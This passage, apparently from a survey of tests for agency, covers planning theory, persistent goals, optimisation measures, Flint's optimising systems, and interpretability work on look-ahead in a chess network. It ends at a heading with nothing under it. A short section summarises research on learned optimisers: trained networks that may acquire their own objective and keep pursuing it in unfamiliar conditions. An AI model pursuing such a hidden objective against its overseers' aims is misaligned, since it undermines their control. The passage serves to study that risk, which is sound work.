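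Edward McClennen would allow planners to be more stubborn than Bratman would. He discusses Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a short illness, and the money arrives before the time to drink it. McClennen thinks a person with a policy of sticking to such plans should drink, since only someone with that policy could have won the money. Bratman replies that by the afternoon drinking will obviously do her no good, but he allows that someone designing a planning machine could reasonably build in McClennen's policy if it worked better overall. Planners can therefore differ a good deal in how easily they change course, and anyone applying the test has to say how much resistance to changing plans is enough.

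Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, doubt that consistency and coherence are separate demands of reason. They think what matters is whether people have good reasons for their actions. A test for planning doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a candidate can habitually keep its plans consistent whether or not reason requires it.

### Goals that persist

In 1990 two computer scientists, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned Bratman's account into formal logic. They defined intention in steps, starting from what an agent believes and what it has chosen to pursue:

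1. The agent has a goal that something, call it *p*, will be true later. This means that *p* comes true in every future the agent has chosen from among those it believes possible.
2. The agent believes that *p* is not true yet.
3. The agent will not drop the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* can never be true. A goal that meets these three conditions is a *persistent goal*.
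4. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of doing it while believing, just beforehand, that one is about to do it. Doing it by accident would not count.

The definition reproduces the marks that Bratman described. The cook in *Intention Is Choice With Commitment* has one egg, cannot get another in time, and intends to hard-boil the one she has, so it would be irrational for her to intend to make an omelette as well. The definition also fits the case of the bombers. The children die in every future that Strategic Bomber has chosen, so their deaths are among his goals in the thin sense of the first step. But this goal is not persistent, because if he learned that the school was empty, he would drop the goal at once and still bomb the plant.

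A delivery robot has enough power for one delivery. Parcels A and B are each worth 10 points. A is four minutes away, and B is five minutes away in the opposite direction. The robot loses a point for each minute of travel. It recalculates its best move every minute and keeps no record of earlier choices. It starts towards A, which would earn it 6 points after travel, against 5 for B. A minute later, the rest of the trip to A would earn 7 points and turning back for B would earn 4, so it keeps going. Then it receives a message that B is now worth 14 points. Going to B would now earn 8 points, so the robot turns round.

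For the first minute, this robot looked just like one committed to delivering A. It then gave up on A while believing that A was undelivered and could still be delivered, so delivering A was never a persistent goal. An investigator could discover this only by sending news that made A less attractive without making it impossible. The robot's choice was reasonable, since a committed robot would have carried on to A and ended up a point worse off. But if each recalculation took two minutes, the robot would gain one point by switching and lose two by recalculating, so a habit of not reconsidering would have been better.

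Read strictly, the definition would also exclude many people, because people often drop a plan when something better comes up. Cohen and Levesque therefore allow a goal to depend on a background condition, so that the agent may also drop the goal when the condition no longer holds. For instance, a student who intends to catch a train only because she has an exam may drop that intention if the exam is cancelled. This makes the definition more realistic, but there must be some limit on which conditions count. If the condition could be "A is still the best option", the robot would meet the definition without being committed to anything.

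Software engineers used these ideas to build belief-desire-intention systems. Such a system stores beliefs about its surroundings, its goals, and the plans it has adopted. It updates its beliefs, looks for plans that suit its goals, checks them against those it has already adopted, and carries out the next step. An early example was the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed in the 1980s. Programmers usually write the plans in advance, so the system adopts plans but doesn't create them.

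In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff used simulated agents of this kind to study how often a planner should reconsider. "Bold" agents finished a plan before thinking again, while "cautious" ones reconsidered at every step. The bold agents did better when their world changed slowly, and the cautious ones did better when it changed fast. This supports Bratman's view that stable plans are useful because thinking takes time and resources, and that the right amount of stability depends on the circumstances. It also gives an investigator reason not to rely on labels. A file named "intentions" is evidence of planning only if the agent uses its contents to rule out options and keeps to them when new information makes an alternative tempting.

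### A test from animal learning

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts because of what its action will bring about. In Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then injected some of the rats with lithium chloride after they ate the pellets, which made them ill. After several such pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets. Rats in a comparison group also became ill, but not after eating the pellets. The rats could then press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food.

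Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed the lever less than the others. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets. If pressing had been a fixed response to the sight of the lever, the illness should not have reduced it.

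In 1982, Adams varied how much training rats received. Rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less once the pellets had been devalued, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as before. With enough practice, pressing had apparently become a habit. The test therefore classifies a behaviour at a particular time, so the same animal can pass early in training and fail later.

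Passing is good evidence that the rat represents the result of its action and cares about it, which matters for the belief-desire account of intention. It is much weaker evidence of a plan, because the rat did not need to commit in advance, work out intermediate steps, or turn down an option because of an earlier decision. The delivery robot has no persistent goals, yet it would pass too, since it would stop heading for parcel A if A became worthless.

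The overtrained rats show that persistence isn't enough for planning either, because they kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. A planner keeps its goal and tries different ways to reach it, so a better experiment would block the usual route to something the animal still wanted and offer it a distraction.

### More demanding lists

Planning can also be one item on a longer list. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo wanted to know whether future AI systems might seek power over people, and he proposed six abilities that make a system more goal-directed:

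- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it;
- planning, or considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones;
- consequentialism, or choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are distant in space or time;
- coherence, or being unified behind the plan it judges best;
- flexibility, or adapting plans as circumstances change.

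Each of these comes in degrees, and Ngo did not claim the list was complete. He thought a calculator probably has none of them, while a satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic is consequentialist to a limited extent. A group could have them even if none of its members scored highly on them.

Ngo considers a system better at planning the more courses of action it considers, whereas Bratman's planner saves effort by refusing to consider options that conflict with what it has already decided. A delivery robot improved to compare thousands of long routes every minute would score highly on Ngo's criteria of planning and flexibility but still have no persistent goals. A person who makes one sensible plan and keeps to it would do well by Bratman's test but only moderately by Ngo's. Programmers implement Ngo's kind of planning as search, in which a system generates possible actions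 and compares them.

The difference makes sense given their aims. Bratman was describing how people with limited time manage their lives. Ngo was worried about systems that could find unexpected ways to pursue large goals, and such a system could be dangerous without ever committing to a plan. Ngo's list is probably more useful for a safety review. But self-awareness and scale would be odd requirements for agency in general, since a child building a sandcastle has no distant goals and is surely an agent.

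### Whether planning excludes too much

One objection to treating planning as the mark of agency is that much of what we call action involves no plan. A cat stalking a bird and ants building a nest are surely acting, but it is far from clear that they have partial plans which they fill in over time. People also act without plans, as when someone catches a ball thrown at them without warning.

Bratman can accept all this. He writes about "planning agents like us", meaning agents with limited resources and a strong need for coordination, and he allows that people may sometimes act intentionally without an intention. Planning agents are then only one kind of agent, so a cat that fails the test may still be an agent of another kind. The objection is more serious for Bent's definition, because it makes multi-step planning a minimum requirement.

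Sergio Tenenbaum doubts that planning agents are a distinct kind. Making an omelette takes time and has parts, such as buying milk and breaking eggs, and the cook must fit these together whether or not she planned them yesterday. Tenenbaum argues that the same rational requirements apply to carrying out a plan and to being in the middle of an action, so a theory of rationality needs no separate state of intending for the future. If he is right, the planning test picks out people who act over longer periods, and they differ from the stalking cat only in degree.

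The test could also exclude a being far more capable than we are. Bratman's first reason for having plans is that deliberation takes time and effort. A being that could work out the best action instantly would lose nothing by deciding everything at the last moment, unless others needed to know in advance what it would do. It might have few plans or none, but it would be strange to say that it wasn't an agent.

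## How to check whether outcomes are being optimised

A being that decides everything at the last moment would have no plans to find, but it would still keep getting what it wanted. Some tests of agency are therefore based only on the outcomes a system brings about, not on its intentions or plans. Since every system brings about some outcome, each test needs a further condition, such as that the system corrects its errors along the way or that the outcome is improbably good.

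### Purpose as feedback from a goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose without mentioning what goes on inside a system. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, so the flight of a thrown stone is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, by which they meant a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful. A clock's is not, although its designer had a purpose, because its movement isn't directed at any final condition. A gun's isn't either,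 since someone can just as well fire it at random.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed towards a goal, but acknowledges that this phrase is vague and relies on the stricter idea of negative feedback. A system has negative feedback when the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next. For example, a target-seeking torpedo turns to reduce the gap between its heading and the ship's position. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

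An investigator can check for feedback by moving the goal while the system is pursuing it. The torpedo will turn to follow the ship. A frog striking at a fly probably won't adjust, because the strike is over before a signal from its eyes could reach its muscles. Rosenblueth and colleagues still counted the strike as purposeful, though they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback. They could reconcile these claims by saying that the frog saw the fly before it struck.

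A system can use feedback and still fail to reach its goal. A machine steering towards a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, and swing further each time until it misses. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares this with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. Someone who checked only whether the water arrived would miss that the patient was steering towards a goal.

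The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly all of this. The 1943 essay defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a still object would then "behave" whenever other things moved around it. He also complained that the essay never defined "correlation". He took the essay to be using the word in its ordinary sense, in which things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. This complaint is more serious, because everything that comes to rest is in some spatial relation to something else. If any such relation can be a goal, then a stone lying against a wall fails to count as having reached a goal only because the essay also requires feedback.

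Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They also criticised him for not giving his own account of purpose. Taylor accepted this but denied that it weakened his objections, and he was right, since a definition can be too broad whether or not anyone has a better one. But his objections to their wording don't count against disturbing a system to see whether it corrects itself.

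### Optimisation in bits

The feedback test does not measure how much a system achieves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), based on how small a target the system hits. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better and a way of counting them. Then:

optimisation in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

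A panel of ten lamps, each either on or off, has 1,024 possible configurations. Someone wants the first seven lamps on and doesn't care about the other three, and the panel ends up with the first seven on. Eight configurations, including this one, are at least as good, because the last three lamps can be in any of eight combinations. A random configuration would therefore do as well with a probability of 8 in 1,024, or 1 in 128. Since 128 is 2 to the power of 7, the outcome contains 7 bits of optimisation.

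The result depends on the ranking. Suppose a second person is happy with anything except the first seven lamps all being on. For her this outcome is among the worst, so all 1,024 configurations are at least as good and the result is 0 bits. The result also depends on how we count outcomes. If we describe the panel only by how many of the first seven lamps are on, there are eight possible outcomes, from none to seven. For the first person, only having all seven on is as good as the outcome reached, so the result is 3 bits.

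Counting all outcomes equally also makes little sense when some are likely anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability, the probability of an outcome at least that good if nobody acted. If each lamp comes on by itself nine times out of ten, the first seven will all be on about 48% of the time, and the optimisation falls to about 1.1 bits.

The easiest way to misuse the measure is to choose the ranking after seeing the outcome. Anyone can rank the configuration that was reached above all the others, which gives the full 10 bits whatever happened. Yudkowsky raises this problem when he asks how we know that nobody wanted some random-looking series of thirty coin flips. He answers that we must use some of our evidence to infer what a mind wants, and then predict the rest better than we could have without supposing a mind. For the lamps, we would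 write down the ranking, scramble the panel, and see whether the first seven come on again.

The strength of the evidence for an optimiser depends on how probable the actual outcome is with an optimiser compared with how probable it is without one. Bits don't measure this directly, even when the ranking of outcomes is fixed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined knowing in advance that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits would then be evidence *against* an optimiser, although an outcome that good would arise by chance only once in 1,024 times.

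Another objection is that the measure doesn't account for difficulty. In the discussion of the 2023 post, a critic imagined two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but under the measure, pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation. Earlier in the same discussion, Alex Altair, who works on definitions of optimisation, had defended Yudkowsky's formula as a measure of how much optimisation is happening, much as length measures how much of an object there is. For Altair, optimisation itself is just a system's state moving up an ordering.

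This explains the formula's purpose, but it doesn't help with the buttons. A better reply is that the default probabilities should reflect that the best possible world is not so improbable when it is one press away. The critic considered this reply and thought that finding the right default was the entire problem. That seems fair, because it is easy to say how often lamps come on by themselves but much harder to say how likely a taco is by default in a desert.

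A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three seems more impressive if second place is nearly as good as first than if it is barely better than last. The 2023 post uses numerical scores to include these differences, but the result then depends on the score of the worst outcome, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. Altair thinks that agents need such scores but optimisation doesn't. Suppose a system prefers E to D, D to C, C to B and B to A. That ordering isn't enough to choose between a 70% chance of D with a 30% chance of B, and a 60% chance of E with a 40% chance of A. The choice also depends on how much better E is than D. On this view, something that only moves up an ordering can optimise without being an agent.

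### Flint's optimising systems

Measuring how improbable an outcome is doesn't show what would have happened if someone had interfered. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) makes interference central to its definition of an optimising system. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin, and still does so when something disturbs it along the way.

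To apply this definition, an investigator would:

1. Draw the boundary widely enough to include both whatever does the work and whatever it works on.
2. Say which configurations make up the target set.
3. Start the system from many other configurations and see which of them lead to the target set. These make up the basin.
4. Disturb the system on its way and see whether it still arrives.

The investigator does not need to divide the system into an agent and its environment. Flint gives the example of a sealed site containing builders, materials, food and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders replace them, and the contents of the site still end up arranged as a house.

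His simplest case is a computer running a program that finds the square root of two. The program starts from a guess, *x*, and repeatedly changes it by a small step that lowers (*x*² − 2)², which is zero only when *x*² equals 2. A guess of 1 becomes 1.004, then gradually rises to 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 2 while the program is running, the next step brings it to 1.984, and it then gradually falls to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a central variable like this.

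The basin is smaller than Flint says. He includes every number that the computer can store as a guess, but from −1 the program goes to the negative square root. From 0 it stops immediately, because the slope there is zero. From 100 the first step overshoots so far that the guesses grow until the program fails. The program is still an optimising system, but someone who relied on its purpose instead of trying different starting points would not have discovered the smaller basin.

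Flint's second case is a billiard table with balls rolling on it. If someone nudges one ball while they are rolling, the balls will probably come to rest in a very different arrangement from the one they would otherwise have reached. They don't tend towards any particular arrangement despite such disturbances, so he concludes that the table is not an optimising system.

This is right if the target has to be an arrangement of the balls. But if we describe a configuration by the balls' speeds as well as their positions, "every ball at rest" is a small part of the possible configurations, and friction brings the table there from any ordinary start, however often someone nudges a ball. So whether the table counts as an optimising system depends on which target we choose. The same is true of a satellite. Flint says it is not an optimising system because it doesn't return to its old orbit after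 a push, but if it is low enough for the atmosphere to slow it down, it tends towards another target, which is wreckage on the ground.

A tree growing in a sealed plot of fertile ground is Flint's best example of optimisation without a separate optimiser. The basin includes any configuration that contains a viable tree, even one that is only a seed. The target set contains the many configurations in which the tree is fully grown. If a branch is cut off, the tree still reaches full size, but in a different configuration. The tree's DNA is not a separate optimiser, because each cell has its own copy and DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell and the rest of the tree. Natural selection isn't one either, because it explains how trees came to exist but does not drive the growth of this one. Flint thinks that people look for a central mind with intentions only because they believe they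 have one themselves.

### Robustness and redirectability

Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone pushes it on the way, but a barrier would stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system has the same target but can withstand more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint calls this robustness, and measures it by how many features of a system we can disturb, and by how much, before it stops moving towards its target.

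The robot also makes the system more fragile in some ways. Changing one bit in its memory might disable it, while almost no change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. Listing the disturbances that a system survives is therefore more informative than calling it "robust". For example, a room with a thermostat and heater can return to 20 degrees despite an open window in winter, but not during a heatwave, because the heater can't cool it.

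Redirectability, which Flint calls "retargetability", is how easily a tiny physical change can give an optimising system a new target without stopping it from optimising. A small change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Without a robot, changing where the ball ends up would require reshaping the valley. The tree is in between, since giving it leaves of a different shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

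Flint suggests that redirectability may point to something like agency. It distinguishes the robot from the ball, but it can't be a simple measure of agency. Turning a dial from 20 to 18 degrees redirects a heated room, while we know of no comparably small change that would make a builder want to demolish houses instead of building them. Redirectability may be more useful for identifying who controls a system's target.

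### What passes and what fails

The most obvious objection to Flint's definition is that it makes a ball in a bowl an optimising system. It does the same for a metal bar that is hot at one end, since the bar's temperature evens out however someone heats it. The 1943 classification would probably have excluded the ball as passive, because whoever lifted it up the side supplied the energy for its return.

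Flint accepts the ball rolling downhill as a weak case of optimisation. *Defining optimization*, by researchers at Dovetail, a group working on the mathematical foundations of agency, also accepts such cases. It notes that people care about optimisation because it seems surprising or impressive, which the ball is not. It still counts the ball as an optimiser, but reserves the word "agents" for the more interesting ones. This is consistent, but it means that passing Flint's test is not enough to show that something is an agent in any sense that excludes balls.

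A reviewer of Flint's essay proposed learning as a further criterion. On this view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argued that without this criterion, a discussion of dangerous optimisers has to cover pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, although these need very different solutions. The heated room works in many different winters but does not learn about them, so the reviewer's criterion would probably exclude it, along with the tree.

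The same reviewer observed that Flint's definition closely resembles the mathematical idea of an attractor, a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points. The clause about disturbances then adds nothing, because a disturbance only moves the system to another configuration, and the system will still head for the target if that configuration is in the basin. If so, an investigator who cannot disturb a system midway can learn just as much by starting it from the configuration that the disturbance would have produced.

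It is also unclear what makes a target set "small". The universe tends towards maximum disorder, but Flint denies that it is an optimising system, or at most allows that it is an extremely weak one. He argues that nearly all possible configurations of matter are disordered, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. This argument depends on counting configurations of particles. If we counted broad types of universe instead, the disordered type might be just one among many.

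People can exploit this freedom to make a system look impressive. Suppose a program only sets a number to zero. If the number can have a million values, the program brings a million configurations to one. Adding digits to the number enlarges the basin and leaves the target the same, but setting a longer number to zero is not a greater achievement. Investigators can limit the problem by choosing a description before they test and using it for every system they compare, but they still have to choose one. The bits measure has the same weakness.

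Some goals have no target set. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever their current speed, and Flint points out that someone trying to make money has no final bank balance in mind. We could replace the target set with a ranking of outcomes and ask whether the system keeps moving up it despite disturbances. But then we need to limit which rankings count, because whatever a system does, some ranking will fit it.

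The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different configurations of an isolated system can never become exactly the same one. Yet an optimising system brings many starting points to a few end points, so the differences between the starting points must go somewhere else. In a simple example Yudkowsky had described, someone forces a switch to 1 without knowing how it was set, and has to release the lost uncertainty as waste heat, which nobody cares about. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) develops the idea by classifying the ways an agent can make one part of the world more orderly without reducing disorder overall, such as by releasing waste heat into the surroundings. The paper shows how optimisation can be physically possible, but it starts by separating the agent, the thing it optimises and the environment, which Flint wanted to avoid.

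The heat cannot keep leaving forever, because a sealed chamber with a tree or a team of builders in it will eventually run out of energy and decay into a uniform gas. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only whether a system moves towards its target up to a stated time. The second option is easy to apply and fits Dovetail's view that optimisation can be a temporary property of what a system is doing.

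A more damaging objection is that some methods of optimising don't approach their answer gradually. To find the value of *x* that makes *x*² − 6*x* as low as possible, a program can start with a guess and improve it, or it can use algebra to work out that the slope, 2*x* − 6, is zero when *x* is 3. The second program finds the best answer in one step, and if someone changes that answer to 5 just before it is printed, the program prints 5. Flint's test therefore counts the first program as optimising but not the second, though both do the same job. The frog's strike is similar, since the frog aims well but then cannot correct itself.

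It may be best to accept that a program can solve an optimisation problem without being an optimising system in Flint's sense. The second program does get a positive score on the bits measure, because 3 is better than every other answer. The bits measure is therefore useful for judging whether a system is good at finding high-ranking outcomes, while Flint's test is better for judging whether a system will keep pursuing an outcome when people try to stop it.

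### Comparing the world with and without the system

Flint defines an optimising system without specifying which part of it is the agent. He thinks the definition should leave this open, because there may be no answer. But someone deciding which machine to switch off will want one, and the natural approach is to imagine removing a part and consider what would change.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argued against building a definition on this comparison. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he describes the view he opposes: a system optimises for a goal if the goal does better than it would if the system did not exist or if someone had randomly scrambled its parts. A water bottle's cap passes this test, because without it the water would evaporate or spill, but the cap is only a rigid object that someone made to keep water in.

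The cap is easy to exclude in other ways, for example because it is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as something with a goal. Filan therefore added a case that is harder to describe simply, his own liver. Without it he would soon be unable to earn anything, so it makes his bank balance much higher than it would otherwise be. Yet it seems absurd to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance. Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to how a system works inside.

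Flint thinks he can exclude the cap without looking inside it. A capped bottle only keeps water where it already is, so the basin is no larger than the target set, and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. In this case, the result depends on what the water does, not on a convenient choice of basin. An ordinary cap fails even if we define the basin to include the whole room, because the water doesn't go back in. If the room were sealed and the cap let water molecules in but not out, the bottle would pass the test, because molecules from all over the room would eventually collect in it.

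Flint's answer about the liver is less satisfying. He says that a person earning money and the economy around them together form an optimising system, and that asking whether the liver is the part that optimises is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This avoids the absurd conclusion that the liver is optimising the person's income, but it also stops us from saying that the person is optimising it and the liver is not, which seems true.

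Filan's later argument shows that the comparison can also miss real optimisers. He adapted it from a kind of thought experiment named after Harry Frankfurt. In Filan's version, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. She seems responsible for shooting him, although she could not have avoided it.

Suppose Filan is playing the board game Go, and playing well. He imagines what would happen after various moves and chooses those that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts playing badly. Removing Filan would therefore make his side *more* likely to win. He is obviously trying to win, but the comparison with his absence implies that he isn't optimising for a win, and might even suggest that he is trying to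 lose.

One reply to Filan's argument is that if he cared only about his side winning, he would do better to let Shin play, so perhaps his goal is to win by himself. But he doesn't know that Shin is there. The same reply illustrates this difficulty with another Alice, who has spent her life in a room with a button. Everyone has given her excellent evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. Someone who looked only at the outcomes would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To avoid this mistake, an investigator has to ask what pressing the button would do in the situations her evidence supports, which requires finding out what she believes.

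Filan thinks Flint's definition probably gives the right result for the Go player, at least against a weaker opponent. The opponent's moves act as disturbances, and Filan's side recovers from them and wins. But while Shin is in the room, he is part of the system too, and a test of the whole system doesn't show which of them is responsible for the win. To learn about Filan alone, an investigator would need to watch Filan play again without Shin, from several difficult positions.

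## How to check for search inside the system

On one view, whether something is an agent depends on how it works, and its effects are only evidence of that. On this view, Filan's liver isn't the agent, even though it raises his bank balance, because nothing in it compares ways of earning money. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the idea precise by defining an optimiser as a system that searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser by this definition, because it keeps water in without searching for anything.

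One reason to check for search inside an AI system is that the system may have acquired an objective nobody chose. Training a neural network is a search, since a learning algorithm adjusts the network's settings to improve a score. Most of the resulting networks, such as those that label images, probably don't search themselves. But training could produce a network that does, and its objective might differ from the score used in training. In unfamiliar conditions, such a network would probably keep pursuing its own objective, because it works out its actions from that objective.

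### Four things to look for

The definition gives an investigator a checklist:

1. The system produces or stores several candidates, such as possible moves.
2. It gives them scores.
3. It selects a candidate because of its score.
4. What the system then does depends on which candidate it selected.

The delivery robot that recalculated its best move every minute meets all four conditions. It gives points to two candidates, going to parcel A and going to parcel B, and heads for the one with the higher score. An investigator can check the last condition by changing a score while the robot is running, as the message about parcel B did. A robot that calculated the same scores but always drove to the nearest parcel would fail that condition.

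The program that used algebra to find the lowest value of *x*² − 6*x* also fails, because it calculates the answer directly, without trying any others. The definition therefore excludes some systems that are extremely good at finding the best option. Hubinger and colleagues were interested in search because they expected it to give a system a coherent objective, but they acknowledged that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

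### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, responded in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimiser" for two different things. In selection, a system can try an option, see how good it is and discard it for another, and only the final choice matters. In control, a system acts in the world as it goes along and gets only one attempt.

Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot fly ten routes and keep the best. It may have a simple model of where its target is, but he suspects, though he isn't sure, that it calculates its course from a formula rather than by comparing possible courses. If so, it is a controller with no selection inside it, and Hubinger and colleagues would not count it as an optimiser.

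A chess program is a controller, because it cannot take back a move in a real game, but it also contains a search. Before each move, it tries out many possibilities on a model of the board and discards most of them. Demski thinks the best way we know to make a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. However, the search depends on the model being accurate. If the model has a mistaken rule about castling, the program could choose moves that are excellent according to the model and still lose the real game.

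Sorting algorithms are harder to place. Shuffling a pack of cards until it happens to be in order is selection, though a very slow kind. A more sensible program swaps neighbouring items in a list that are in the wrong order until there are none left. It never compares one complete ordering with another. It corrects errors as a controller does, but only the final order matters. Another common method repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and puts it next. This meets all four conditions on the checklist if they are read literally, with the numbers as candidates and their sizes as scores.

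Calling this last program an agent would be strange. Search should count as a sign of agency only if the candidates are actions the system could take and their scores depend on what would happen if it took them.

Demski also thinks the definition is too narrow, since things seem to become "agent-like" before they contain any search. He describes plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals without an apparent target represented inside them. He is less sure that selection and control are two kinds of system, and suggests they may be two ways of analysing the same system.

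### When the candidates are sequences of actions

Suppose a chess program looks three moves ahead and has 30 legal moves at each step, which gives it 27,000 sequences to examine. It scores the positions they lead to, allowing for the opponent's best reply, and plays the first move of the sequence it selects.

This is planning as computer scientists usually understand it, and it is also optimisation, because the program chooses the sequence by its score. An investigator who found such a search would know what the program was aiming at and how it would try to get there. She would not yet know whether it had plans in Bratman's sense, since it might discard the sequence after one move and start again.

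### The lookup table

A program can play noughts and crosses by working through every possible continuation and choosing a move with the best guaranteed result. The game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so someone could run this program on all of them and record its moves in a table. A second program could then play by looking up each move in that table. The two programs would make the same moves against every opponent, but only the first compares possible moves by their results.

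In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table to argue that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. He imagined programmers listing every hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. The machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour, but Block thought that it had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers.

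One might object that this is true of any machine people program. Block replied that a machine with its own methods of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whereas someone had already thought of every clever remark his machine makes. He compared his machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. One might also object that the table could not be built, since by one rough estimate it would have to hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that a claim about what intelligence is must also hold for merely imaginable machines.

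Block was writing about intelligence, but defenders of inner criteria can similarly argue that the table isn't an agent, since it reproduces a planner's moves without planning. They have to state their criterion carefully, because Block's machine does search its list for conversations that match what someone has typed. They must reply that the machine scores conversations by whether they match, not by what saying the next line would achieve.

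Those who judge agents by behaviour can accept the table as an agent. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in the ways essential to a speaker would know the language as much as a human does, however different its mechanism. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this rather than its inner processes. One can also consider how the table was made. Someone had to run the search that filled it in, so the table and the process that created it together contain a planner.

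The best answer depends on the purpose of the verdict. The difference between the two programs doesn't matter to someone who only wants to beat them at noughts and crosses, but it does to someone who wants to know what they would do on a larger board, because the table has no entries for one, while the searching program needs only new rules. Some theorems also state that sufficiently adaptive behaviour requires a model of the world, which would limit how much systems that behave alike can differ internally.

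The size of the table matters in practice, even if it doesn't matter to Block's argument. No computer could store a move for every chess position, so a small program that plays well in unfamiliar positions must be working out at least some of its moves. But it may be using rules of thumb rather than searching, and researchers have to look inside the program to find out which.

### Looking ahead in chess

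In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a separate search program. The researchers studied only the part of the network that proposes moves, which takes one position as input and produces its answer in a single pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not.

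Leela's network keeps separate activity for each square of the board, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. They altered a puzzle slightly, for example by adding a piece, and copied the activity for one square from the altered puzzle into the network's run on the original. If the network then became much less likely to choose the correct move, the activity they had replaced held information the network needed.

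The square where a piece would land on the third move of the solution, two turns later, was unusually important. Interfering with it in one of the later layers typically had enough effect to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. This was more than three times the average effect for the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple program for reading information from a network's activity, to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random settings.

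This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. It is weaker evidence of search, because the experiments followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. The researchers also chose difficult puzzles where looking ahead was likely to help. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also reported evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves, and found that its look-ahead behaviour varies greatly with the position.

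A network can compute the right move internally and still output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the solution but the final output was a different move. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. In 97% of them, when the network was given the positions that would follow, it estimated better chances for itself after the correct move than after the one it had chosen.

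Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favoured safe play, since the solutions often required a sacrifice. When they adjusted the network's activity to counteract this, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A system can therefore contain a procedure that finds the best move while something else determines what it does, so investigators need to check the last condition on the list separately.

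### Making plans in Sokoban

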